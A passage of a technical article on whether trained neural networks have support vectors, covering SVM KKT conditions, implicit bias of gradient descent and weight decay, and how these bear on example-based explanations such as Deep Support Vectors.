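# Extracting support vectors from trained neural networks to explain their decisions

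## What support vectors are and what they could explain

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes using a boundary it learns from labelled examples. Only a few of those examples, called support vectors, affect where the boundary ends up, and they lie nearer to it than the rest. Because support vectors are training examples, a person can look at them to understand what rule the machine has learned.

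Unlike an SVM, a trained deep neural network is a list of weights, no part of which is recognisably a training example. Several groups of researchers have tried to find or synthesise examples that would serve as support vectors for an already trained network. *Deep Support Vectors* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest. It generates images from ordinary image classifiers without using the training data, and proposes inferring each classifier's decision rule from those images. How far to trust such inferences depends on how much of SVM theory carries over to networks. An example with four points shows nearly all of that theory.

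### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The margin of a labeled example is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive if the classifier gets the example right and negative if it gets it wrong. The margin of a training set is the smallest margin of any example in it.

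With two classes, a single score is enough. A linear classifier computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per input feature and $b$ is a constant offset, and it outputs class $+1$ if $f(x)$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Its boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$, a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface (a hyperplane) in more. An example $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ has margin $y f(x)$.

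Doubling both $w$ and $b$ doubles every margin but doesn't move the boundary, so the raw margin means little by itself. Dividing it by the length of $w$ removes this dependence on scale and gives $y f(x)/\|w\|$, the signed geometric distance from $x$ to the boundary, which is negative for examples on the wrong side.

### The hard-margin SVM and its KKT conditions

If one straight boundary separates the two classes without error, in general infinitely many do. The hard-margin SVM picks the one whose distance to the nearest training examples is greatest. In *Machine learning*, the text of a lecture first given in 1996, Gammerman (2025) compares this boundary to a magnetic rod that is free to move between the two groups of points. The rod's field spreads outwards until it touches the nearest examples on either side, and those contacts hold the rod in place.

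To make this a calculation, scale $w$ and $b$ so that the nearest examples have margin exactly 1. Their distance from the boundary is then $1/\|w\|$, and making that large is the same as making $\|w\|$ small:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Cortes and Vapnik (1995) note in *Support-Vector Networks* that the solution is unique. The four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions identify it. A solution of a constrained optimisation problem must satisfy these conditions under mild regularity assumptions. They involve one extra number per training example, its multiplier $\lambda_i$.

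- Primal feasibility: $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1$. Every example is on its correct side, with a margin of at least 1.
- Dual feasibility: $\lambda_i\ge 0$. No multiplier is negative.
- Complementary slackness: $\lambda_i\,[\,y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-1\,]=0$. An example with a margin above 1 must have multiplier zero.
- Stationarity: $w=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i x_i$ and $\sum_i\lambda_i y_i=0$. The weights are a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and its multiplier.

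Stationarity comes from adding the constraints to the objective, weighted by their multipliers, and setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero. (Lee and colleagues treat $b$ as one more weight, attached to a constant input of 1. In that version $b=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i$ replaces the second equation.)

By complementary slackness, every comfortably classified example has a multiplier of zero, so it drops out of the sum in the stationarity equation. That equation then expresses the weights in terms of the few examples with non-zero multipliers, which are the support vectors. The attempts to find support vectors in deep networks all start from some version of this equation.

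Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the KKT conditions are also sufficient for optimality in a convex problem such as this one. So one can verify a proposed SVM by checking four conditions, without running an optimiser.

### Four points, worked through

In a small example, the positive points are $(1,1)$ and $(3,2)$, and the negative points are $(-1,-1)$ and $(-2,-3)$. The proposed solution is $w=(0.5,0.5)$ and $b=0$, so the score is half the sum of the coordinates and the boundary is the line $x_1+x_2=0$.

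| Point | Label | Score | Margin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $+1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0.25$ |
| $(3,2)$ | $+1$ | $2.5$ | $2.5$ | $0$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $0.25$ |
| $(-2,-3)$ | $-1$ | $-2.5$ | $2.5$ | $0$ |

All margins are at least 1 and no multiplier is negative. The two points with margin 2.5 have multiplier zero, as complementary slackness demands. For stationarity,

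$$0.25\cdot(1,1)\;-\;0.25\cdot(-1,-1)=(0.5,0.5)=w,$$

and $0.25-0.25=0$. The four conditions hold, so this is the SVM for these data, and its support vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each lies $1/\|w\|=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from the boundary.

If we delete $(3,2)$ and $(-2,-3)$ and train again, only the constraints $w_1+w_2+b\ge1$ and $w_1+w_2-b\ge1$ remain. Adding them gives $w_1+w_2\ge1$, and the shortest vector that satisfies this is $(0.5,0.5)$. With those weights the two constraints become $b\ge0$ and $b\le0$, so $b=0$ and the classifier is the same as before.

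The same result holds for any hard-margin SVM. If we remove any examples whose multipliers are zero, the old $w$, $b$ and remaining multipliers still satisfy all four conditions on the smaller data set, so they are still optimal. Since the optimum is unique, retraining gives exactly the same $w$ and $b$. Exact equality is a demanding standard for a neural network.

Deleting the support vector $(1,1)$, by contrast, changes the classifier. The SVM for the other three points has $w=(0.32,0.24)$ and $b=-0.44$. The distance from the boundary to the nearest examples grows from 1.41 to 2.5, and some inputs change class. For example, the score of $(0.5,0.5)$ falls from $0.5$ to $-0.16$.

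Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, used this asymmetry to estimate how well an SVM will do on new data. Their method leaves out each training example in turn, retrains the SVM on the rest, and tests it on the omitted example. If that example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the SVM still classifies it correctly, so errors can occur only when the omitted example is a support vector. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the fraction of training examples that are support vectors. They tighten the bound by counting only linearly independent support vectors. For the four points, the bound is 50%, too loose to be useful, and the actual number of errors is zero.

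On real data the fraction can be far smaller. Gammerman gives 3% to 5% as the usual range. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik trained three types of SVM on handwritten digits and found that each built its boundary from about 4% of the database, and that the three subsets overlapped strongly. They saw this as promising for compressing databases. I think the implications for explanation are mixed. A person can inspect a short list of examples, but if quite different classifiers share most of their support vectors, those vectors reveal at least as much about the data as about any one classifier.

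### On the margin, and at the low end of it

Complementary slackness puts support vectors where $y f(x)=1$, whereas the decision boundary is where $f(x)=0$. Lee and colleagues write that the condition makes support vectors "lie on the decision boundary", although a few lines later they give the right equation, $|f(x)|=1$, for synthesising them. In the example, the support vector $(1,1)$ is clearly positive, 1.41 units from the boundary, while $(1,-1)$ is on the boundary and belongs to neither class. The difference would be visible with images. The classifier cannot assign a picture on the boundary between deer and horse to either class, but it correctly classifies a support vector for "deer", though by a smaller margin than most other deer.

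Support vectors have the lowest margins in the training set, although the phrase "maximum-margin classifier" suggests that they have high ones. Training maximises the smallest margin, and the support vectors are the examples that attain it. The high-margin points in the table are the ones with multiplier zero.

A training point can have the smallest margin and still have a multiplier of zero. If we add a fifth point to the earlier example, $(2,0)$ with label $+1$, its margin is 1, but stationarity forces its multiplier to zero, and deleting it changes nothing. Cortes and Vapnik call every point with $y_i f(x_i)=1$ a support vector, including this one. Others use a stricter definition that requires a non-zero multiplier. The stricter definition suits methods that solve for the multipliers.

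Because support vectors have low margins, they tend to be odd examples. Boser and colleagues printed sixteen support vectors for one digit class, ranked by multiplier from 1.37 down to 0.429, and observed that those with the largest multipliers are atypical. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik, in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, used this to clean a set of 7,300 digit images from real mail. A person re-examined the support vectors whose removal would widen the margin most and threw out the meaningless or mislabelled ones, keeping legitimate examples of rare handwriting. The test error of a linear classifier fell from 15.2% to 10.5%. Inspecting support vectors was therefore already useful more than thirty years ago, though it revealed mistakes in the data more than it described the digit.

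When the classes overlap, Cortes and Vapnik's soft-margin version allows examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes them. Its support vectors can include these examples, which are even less typical of their class than those on the margin.

### What "black box" means, and what access the methods need

Lee and colleagues call deep networks black boxes and the SVM a white box. They mean that a network is hard to understand, because even with access to all its weights, we can't read a decision criterion from them. In computer security, "black box" usually means a model that outsiders can query but not open.

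The methods based on KKT conditions address only the first problem. In a network, the stationarity condition equates the weights with a sum of gradients, each scaled by a multiplier. Each gradient gives how the loss on one example would change with each weight. Checking the equation therefore requires the weights and a way to compute gradients, and somebody who can only submit images to a web service and receive labels has neither. Lee and colleagues warn that models behind cloud interfaces no longer keep their training data private, but their own procedure starts from the full set of weights.

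Selecting support vectors from the training set requires access to that set, but generating them requires only the model, at least in principle.

### Explaining by example

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the rule a model applies across inputs. Feature attribution, the most familiar kind of local explanation, measures how much each part of an input contributes to the prediction, and is often shown as a heat map over an image. For example, the linear classifier above gives the point $(3,2)$ a score of 2.5, of which the first coordinate contributes 1.5 and the second 1.0.

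Support vectors divide the same score differently. Substituting the stationarity equation into $f$ gives

$$f(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)+b,$$

so each support vector contributes in proportion to its similarity to the new input, and for $(3,2)$ the two contribute 1.25 each. Cortes and Vapnik's general version replaces the dot product with another similarity function, which allows curved boundaries, but somebody has to choose that function before training. A deep network learns its own features along the way, and this is one reason why the formula does not transfer directly.

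Lee and colleagues present support vectors as a global explanation because the same few enter every prediction. Support vectors are related to prototypes, which are examples, or parts of examples, that represent what a model associates with a class. A prototype is usually a typical case, whereas a support vector lies near the boundary between classes.

Lee and colleagues use deer to illustrate how support vectors could help. Suppose most of the deer in a training set have antlers. Deer shed their antlers in winter, so a classifier that relies on them will do worse on winter photographs, but inspecting a network's weights would not reveal this. With an SVM, they argue, one could look at the support vectors for "deer", notice that they all have prominent antlers, and expect errors on deer without antlers, even before any winter photographs are available.

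Even if every support vector for a class shares a feature, a hard-margin SVM may not use that feature. Suppose the first coordinate records antlers and the second some feature of body shape, and the training set is one deer at $(1,1)$ and one moose at $(1,-1)$. Both are support vectors, with multipliers of 0.5, so the weights are $0.5\cdot(1,1)-0.5\cdot(1,-1)=(0,1)$. Every support vector for "deer" has antlers, but the weight on antlers is zero because the moose has them too. Support vectors from both classes have to be compared to see which features affect the decision.

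The training set might also contain antlerless deer with large margins. Their multipliers would be zero, so they would not appear among the support vectors, and the classifier might still classify deer correctly in winter. Checking for this requires the training set. Someone who has only the model and some generated images of deer needs another test, such as removing the antlers from a picture and seeing whether the prediction changes.

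For deep networks, a more basic question is whether support vectors exist at all. Lee and colleagues say that they argue for the correspondence with SVMs from intuition and experiment and do not prove it, though theorems cover some narrower classes of network.

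## Why a trained network can have support vectors

An SVM has support vectors because its training solves a margin problem. Neural network training instead uses gradient descent to lower a loss, such as cross-entropy, that does not include the smallest margin or the length of the weight vector. A trained network can still have support vectors, for two separate reasons. First, gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. For some networks, solutions of this kind satisfy the KKT conditions of a margin problem. Second, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, imposes a similar equation on almost any network trained until its weights stop changing.

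### Linear classifiers

The logistic loss on an example with margin $q=yf(x)$ is $\log(1+e^{-q})$. It decreases as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so once a linear classifier separates the training data, scaling up its weights $w$ always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction $w/\|w\|$ can converge.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer et al., 2017) proves that gradient descent converges to the direction of the hard-margin SVM. This holds from any starting point if the data are linearly separable, the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and the step size stays below a bound that depends on the data. With several classes and cross-entropy loss, the same is true for almost all separable data sets.

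The gradient shows why. For the exponential loss $e^{-q}$, which has the same tail as the logistic loss,

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_i e^{-q_i}\,y_i x_i .$$

In the earlier four-point example with $w=c\,(0.5,0.5)$, the support vectors have margin $c$ and the other two points have margin $2.5c$. Each of the other two therefore has $e^{-1.5c}$ times the weight of a support vector in this sum, which is 22% at $c=1$ and 0.06% at $c=5$. As $w$ grows, the gradient approaches a positive combination of the support vectors alone. The accumulated steps also become much larger than the starting weights, so the direction of $w$ approaches that of a positive combination of the support vectors, which is the SVM's stationarity condition.

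Convergence to the SVM direction is very slow. After $t$ steps the distance shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so a training loss near zero is poor evidence that a classifier is close to the SVM.

If the offset $b$ is treated as one more weight, as in Lee and colleagues' version, the theorem leads to the classifier that minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$, which differs slightly from the standard SVM.

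### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by $c>0$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$:

$$f(c\theta;x)=c^k f(\theta;x).$$

Fully connected and convolutional networks qualify if they use the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, and have no biases or skip connections. For these networks, $k$ is the number of layers. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that networks with biases only in the first layer also qualify.

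For such networks the counterpart of the SVM problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

and its stationarity condition is

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i).$$

The gradient of the output with respect to the weights, computed on an example, replaces the example itself. For a linear classifier, the two are the same.

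*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves that any direction in which the weights settle is the direction of a KKT point of this problem. The result requires a loss with an exponential tail, and a training loss that at some moment is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks, it also requires gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary steps requires a smooth network.

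Their proof tracks the quantity $\log(1/\mathcal{L})/\|\theta\|^k$, a smoothed version of the smallest margin divided by $\|\theta\|^k$. Once the network classifies all the data correctly, this quantity never decreases, and because it is bounded, it must level off. There must then be many moments when the direction of the weights barely changes. At those moments the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions, and the limit satisfies them exactly.

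Lyu and Li did not rule out that the direction of $\theta$ keeps moving forever, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction converges under gradient flow for homogeneous networks built from standard layers. Each example's margin divided by $\|\theta\|^k$ therefore also converges, and these limits determine which examples have the lowest margins.

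Homogeneity also gives back the formula that splits a score among support vectors. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x)=k f(\theta;x)$. Substituting the stationarity condition for the first $\theta$ gives

$$f(\theta;x)=\frac1k\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x).$$

This has the form of an SVM's score, where the similarity between two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. Lyu and Li prove the stronger result that the KKT point is the hard-margin SVM for this same similarity function. Unlike an ordinary SVM's, this similarity function depends on the final weights.

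### Why a KKT point may fall short of the maximum margin

For the SVM, the KKT conditions single out the best solution because the problem is convex. The network problem is not. A network with two hidden units and one training example is enough to show what can go wrong. Let

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,u_1x_1)+v_2\max(0,u_2x_2),$$

with the single example $x=(1,2)$ and label $+1$, and start from $u_1=v_1=v_2=1$ and $u_2=-1$. The second unit receives a negative input, outputs zero and gets no gradient, so $u_2$ and $v_2$ never move. The other two weights grow together forever. In direction, the network converges to $u_1=v_1$ with everything else zero, and scaling this to margin 1 gives $u_1=v_1=1$ and $\|\theta\|^2=2$. All the KKT conditions hold, with $\lambda=1$. But the second feature is the stronger one. A network that used only the second unit, with $u_2=v_2=1/\sqrt2$, would reach margin 1 with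 $\|\theta\|^2=1$, which is twice the normalised margin.

The trapped solution isn't even locally optimal, since raising $u_2$ and $v_2$ slightly above zero allows a shorter weight vector. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden units have separate weights, a KKT point is a local optimum if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. The dead unit violates that condition in the limit.

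Support vectors exist at any KKT point, optimal or not, because the stationarity condition holds there. Unlike an SVM, however, a network can have more than one solution. Retraining an SVM without its zero-multiplier examples gives the same classifier. A network's old weights still satisfy the KKT conditions on the smaller data set, but retraining may lead to a different KKT point. So if retraining a network on its supposed support vectors produces a different network, this does not show that the chosen examples were wrong.

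### The last layer on its own

Most classifiers end in a linear layer that turns the last hidden layer's outputs, $h(x)$, into class scores. Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, claim that the weights of this layer converge in direction to a linear SVM fitted to $h(x)$, whatever the architecture of the earlier layers, as long as the training loss goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues had made a more cautious claim, limited to cases where $h(x)$ stops changing after some number of training steps. Li and colleagues try to remove this condition with one sentence, saying that $h(x)$ can vary only within bounds once training has gone on long enough. This is more an assertion than a proof, because bounded changes in $h(x)$ could still shift the SVM's boundary.

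Li and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of networks and SVMs visually. They trained networks on five simulated data sets and on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with only two units in the last hidden layer so that they could plot its outputs. They then fitted an SVM to the same outputs. The two models' boundaries ran in very similar directions. On the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the boundaries matched only partly, diverging around one class whose points were mixed with those of three others. Li and colleagues suggest that the network was stuck in a local minimum.

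For homogeneous networks the claim does hold, and it needs no separate theorem. Write the score as $W\cdot h(x)$. The part of the stationarity condition that concerns $W$ reads

$$W=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,h(x_i),$$

which, together with the other three conditions, is exactly the set of KKT conditions for a linear SVM on the hidden outputs. That smaller problem is convex, so the conditions are sufficient. In the limit, the last layer is the hard-margin SVM for the features that the network ends up with, and the multipliers are the same ones. The ResNets and DenseNets that Li and colleagues tested have skip connections, so for those the evidence remains the plots.

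### Weight decay

The second route needs none of this. Suppose that training minimises the mean loss over $n$ examples plus $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Wherever the gradient of this sum is zero,

$$\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_\theta L_i+\mu\theta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=-\frac{1}{n\mu}\sum_i\nabla_\theta L_i .$$

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim et al., 2023) uses this equation to recover training images from networks trained with losses that no margin theorem covers. The printed version sums the loss instead of averaging it and omits the minus sign. The network only has to be differentiable and to have reached a point of zero gradient, so it can have biases and skip connections and can even misclassify some of the data.

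The equation contains gradients of the loss, whereas the margin problem has gradients of the output. For the logistic loss the chain rule connects them:

$$\nabla_\theta L_i=-s_i\,\nabla_\theta q_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{q_i}} .$$

The weights are therefore also a sum of margin gradients, $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta q_i$, with multipliers $\lambda_i=s_i/(n\mu)$. The factor $s$ falls quickly as the margin grows.

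| Margin $q$ | Factor $s$ | Examples needed to match one at margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 2,600 |

The last column assumes that the margin gradients are similar in size and point the same way. This is a soft form of complementary slackness: no multiplier is exactly zero, but the low-margin examples dominate. With more than two classes, an example has one multiplier for each wrong class, proportional to the probability the network gives that class. A deer that the network nearly mistakes for a horse therefore counts mainly as evidence about the boundary between those two classes.

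The soft multipliers also explain where the hard ones come from. Soudry and colleagues show that in the linear setting without weight decay, if the support vectors span the data, their margins grow at the same rate but keep fixed gaps determined by the ratios of their multipliers. If one support vector has twice the multiplier of another, its margin ends up smaller by $\ln 2\approx0.69$, however large both margins become.

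### When the multipliers rank nothing

Lee and colleagues write their stationarity condition with loss gradients, $\theta=-\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta L_i$. Comparing this with the weight-decay equation shows that setting $\lambda_i=1/(n\mu)$ for every example solves their condition exactly. If the $n$ gradients are linearly independent, which is plausible when a network has many more weights than training examples, this is the only solution. In that case, a mislabelled image and a typical deer image receive the same multiplier, so $\lambda$ cannot be used to rank examples. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a claim that Lee and colleagues make.

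Multiplying each $\lambda_i$ by $s_i$ converts it to the margin form and restores a ranking. Since the $\lambda_i$ are all equal, this ranking is the same as sorting the examples by margin, which takes one forward pass per example and doesn't require solving any equations.

Removing weight decay does not help. Ji and Telgarsky proved that for homogeneous networks with sufficiently smooth gradients (such as those with squared ReLU, but not plain ReLU), the weights and the negative gradient of the total loss converge to the same direction. The total gradient is the unweighted sum of the per-example gradients, so equal multipliers are again a solution in the limit.

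Lee and colleagues do find unequal multipliers that carry information about the data. The differences could come from linearly dependent gradients, weights that are not at a stationary point, a solver that stops early, or multipliers fitted to images that were never in the training set. Whatever the cause, the multipliers might be useful in practice, but the stationarity condition alone doesn't guarantee that a large $\lambda$ marks an important example.

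### How far ordinary training departs from the assumptions

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the margin theorems assume full-batch training without skip connections or data augmentation, but they propose applying the resulting condition even when these assumptions don't hold. Some violations weaken the justification for doing so much more than others.

The theorems describe the limit of infinite training, so Haim and colleagues rely on the weights approximately satisfying the stationarity condition after finite training. The margin theorems also start from a network that classifies every training example correctly, and reaching that point can take a long time. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its training error was still 0.07% after 400 passes through the data and had reached zero by the next reading, at 2,000 passes.

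Weight decay has a similar problem. If training stops where the gradient of the whole objective is a small vector $g$ instead of zero, the two sides of the weight-decay equation differ by $g/\mu$. A typical $\mu$ is around 0.0001, so a leftover gradient of length 0.001 becomes an error of length 10, which may be comparable to the size of the weights.

**Biases and skip connections** break homogeneity because they make different parts of the output grow at different rates as the weights grow. Experiments suggest the effect is mild. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks with and without biases on MNIST, and the normalised margin kept rising in both. Ji and Telgarsky tracked the margin of every CIFAR-10 training image in a standard DenseNet, which has both biases and skip connections, and saw the margins converge.

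Theory has begun to cover non-homogeneous networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) compares such a network with a homogeneous companion and bounds the gap between them by a function of the length of the weights. Under its assumptions, the direction of the weights eventually satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem approximately, and one of the two error terms shrinks as the companion's smallest margin outgrows the gap. Roughly, biases and skip paths matter less as the weights grow, but the result does not determine how much they still matter when a real training run stops.

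Training pipelines for images usually augment the data by cropping, flipping or recolouring each picture at random. The sum in either equation then runs over the altered copies and may not include the original images. At best, an original represents the average gradient of its copies. The margin theorems also require the network to classify every copy correctly, which is harder than fitting the originals.

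Soudry and colleagues found that momentum and small random batches preserve the bias towards the SVM direction, but the Adam optimiser does not. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. On a toy data set with one coordinate stretched twentyfold, gradient descent approached the SVM solution, while the weight vector trained with Adam still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs.

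The margin Adam favours depends on how large the gradients are relative to $\epsilon$, a tiny constant in its update. The step for a weight with gradient $g$ is roughly $g/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, where $v$ is a running average of $g^2$. While gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, the step is close to the sign of $g$. Sign steps are steepest descent under the norm $\|\theta\|_\infty$, the largest absolute weight, so Adam favours the margin measured with that norm. When the loss is nearly zero and gradients fall far below $\epsilon$, the denominator is almost constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, which favours the Euclidean margin. Analyses that drop $\epsilon$ can therefore reach different conclusions from those that keep it, and a real training run may stop in either regime.

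The distinction affects the equation that extraction methods try to solve. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states the KKT conditions for a general norm. The stationarity condition then has a subgradient of $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ (a generalised derivative for norms with corners) in place of $\theta$. This subgradient is $\theta$ itself for the Euclidean norm, but not for $\|\theta\|_\infty$. For a linear classifier with the single example $x=(1,2)$, the weight vector with margin 1 and the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.2,0.4)$, a multiple of $x$. The one with the smallest $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ norm is $(1/3,1/3)$. The example is a support vector in both cases, but in the second no multiple of it equals the weight vector.

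When weight decay is a penalty in the loss, the choice of optimiser matters less, because a point of zero gradient is the same for every optimiser. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. When AdamW converges, the weights balance the rescaled gradients, so the plain sum of gradients no longer equals the weights.

**Batch normalisation.** This does the most damage. A batch-normalisation layer shifts and rescales its inputs to mean zero and variance one over the current batch. Multiplying the preceding weights $W$ by $c$ multiplies those inputs by $c$, and the normalisation then divides the factor out again (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to the variance). The loss on each example is therefore homogeneous of order 0 in $W$, and Euler's identity with $k=0$ gives

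$$W\cdot\nabla_W L_i=0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

So $W$ is perpendicular to each of its own loss gradients, as long as the gradients take the batch statistics into account. No weighted sum of these gradients can equal a non-zero $W$, and the closest sum in Euclidean distance is zero. Training with weight decay therefore has no resting point with non-zero $W$, because taking the dot product of $W$ with the weight-decay equation gives $\|W\|^2=0$. Each gradient step is perpendicular to $W$ and so lengthens it slightly, while decay shortens it. These effects can balance, keeping the length of $W$ steady while its direction continues to change.

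In test mode the layer uses stored averages in place of batch statistics, and the perpendicularity disappears. A solver may then find images whose gradients add up to something close to $W$, but nothing in the training made that equation true. ResNet50, which Lee and colleagues use to generate their ImageNet pictures, has batch normalisation after every convolution, so only its final classification layer is unaffected.

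The weight-decay equation still holds for that final layer in nearly every case on this list, because it requires only that the gradient with respect to the layer's own weights be zero. The representer-point method for selecting training examples builds on this fact.

### When every example is a support vector

Nothing so far limits the number of support vectors. Suppose the $n$ training examples of a linear SVM are mutually perpendicular and have length $r$. Then $w=\sum_i y_i x_i/r^2$ gives each example a margin of exactly 1, so every example is a support vector with the same multiplier, $1/r^2$.

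Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this case is less artificial than it looks. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives broad conditions under which all the training examples become support vectors once the dimension is high enough, and a nearly matching converse. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that, for this to happen with independent features, the dimension must grow faster than linearly with the number of examples. It also finds a sharp transition for Gaussian features.

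A rough calculation shows where the transition should fall. With $d$ independent standard Gaussian features, each example has squared length about $d$, and two examples have a dot product of about $\pm\sqrt d$. One example's dot products with all the others add up to about $\sqrt{nd}$ in magnitude, and the largest of these $n$ sums is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times that. Every multiplier stays positive as long as the largest sum is below $d$, which happens when $d$ exceeds about $2n\ln n$. For 1,000 examples, that is about 14,000 dimensions.

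In a homogeneous network, the relevant vectors are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i)$, which have one coordinate for each weight. A small network for CIFAR-10 images, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, has about four million weights, while 500 training images require about 6,200 dimensions by the rule of thumb. This comparison overstates the difference, because two photographs of deer activate many of the same units and their gradients are far from independent. Even so, Gammerman's figure of 3% to 5% for ordinary SVMs is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of support vectors in a large network.

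Lee and colleagues accept something like this. To explain why they don't look for examples far from the boundary, they argue that when data are scarce in a high-dimensional space, "every sample matters and thus would serve as a DSV". A DSV, or deep support vector, is their name for an example that acts as a support vector in a network. This is a reasonable defence of their sampling, but it undercuts the promise of a short explanation, because if every example is a support vector, the list is the whole training set. In that case, Boser and colleagues' bound on the error rate also rises to 100% and becomes useless, although Hsu and colleagues note that such an SVM can still do well on new data.

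Keeping only the examples with the largest multipliers would shorten the list, but in the near-perpendicular case the multipliers are almost equal, so the cut would be arbitrary. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that an SVM that penalises the sum of the absolute weights resists the effect until much higher dimensions, but this doesn't help with a classifier that has already been trained. Each example's contribution to the score of a particular input $x$, $\lambda_i y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x)$, still varies. Sorting the examples by the size of this contribution could give a short list, but the list would differ for each input, making this a local explanation instead of the global one that Lee and colleagues have in mind.

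## Selecting support vectors from the training set

Someone who has both the weights and the training data can solve the stationarity equation directly. One backward pass per example computes that example's gradient, so the multipliers are the only unknowns.

### Fitting the multipliers

Let $g_i=\nabla_\theta q_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s margin. With more than two classes, a common simplification keeps only the multiplier for the closest competing class. The task is then

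$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\|\theta-\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2 .$$

This is a non-negative least-squares problem. It is convex, so standard solvers find a global minimum. Sorting the examples by $\lambda_i$ then gives the ranking.

Let $r=\theta-\sum_i\lambda_i g_i$ be the part of the weights that the sum does not reproduce at the minimum. Then $g_i\cdot r=0$ for every example with a positive multiplier, and $g_i\cdot r\le0$ for every example with a multiplier of zero. An example therefore gets a multiplier of zero when the other examples already account for anything its gradient could add. Two copies of the same image have the same gradient, so only the sum of their multipliers matters. A total of 0.6 may be split as 0.3 each or as 0.6 and 0, so it is worth checking for near-duplicates before trusting the ranking by multiplier.

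Expanding the square shows that the objective depends on the gradients only through the dot products $g_i\cdot g_j$ and $\theta\cdot g_i$. In a homogeneous network, Euler's theorem gives $\theta\cdot g_i=kq_i$. The fit then depends only on each example's margin $q_i$ and the similarity $g_i\cdot g_j$ of each pair of examples.

Methods that use loss gradients should rank examples by $\lambda_i s_i$, with $s_i=1/(1+e^{q_i})$ as before, because equal multipliers can solve their version of the equation. If two examples have $\lambda=10$ but margins of 1 and 6, their converted multipliers are 2.7 and 0.025. For cross-entropy with several classes, $s_i$ is one minus the probability of the correct class.

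### Memory, projection and the last layer

ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Storing its gradients for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about 2.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. The table of dot products takes only 10 gigabytes, but computing it requires summing 11 million terms for each of its 1.25 billion distinct entries.

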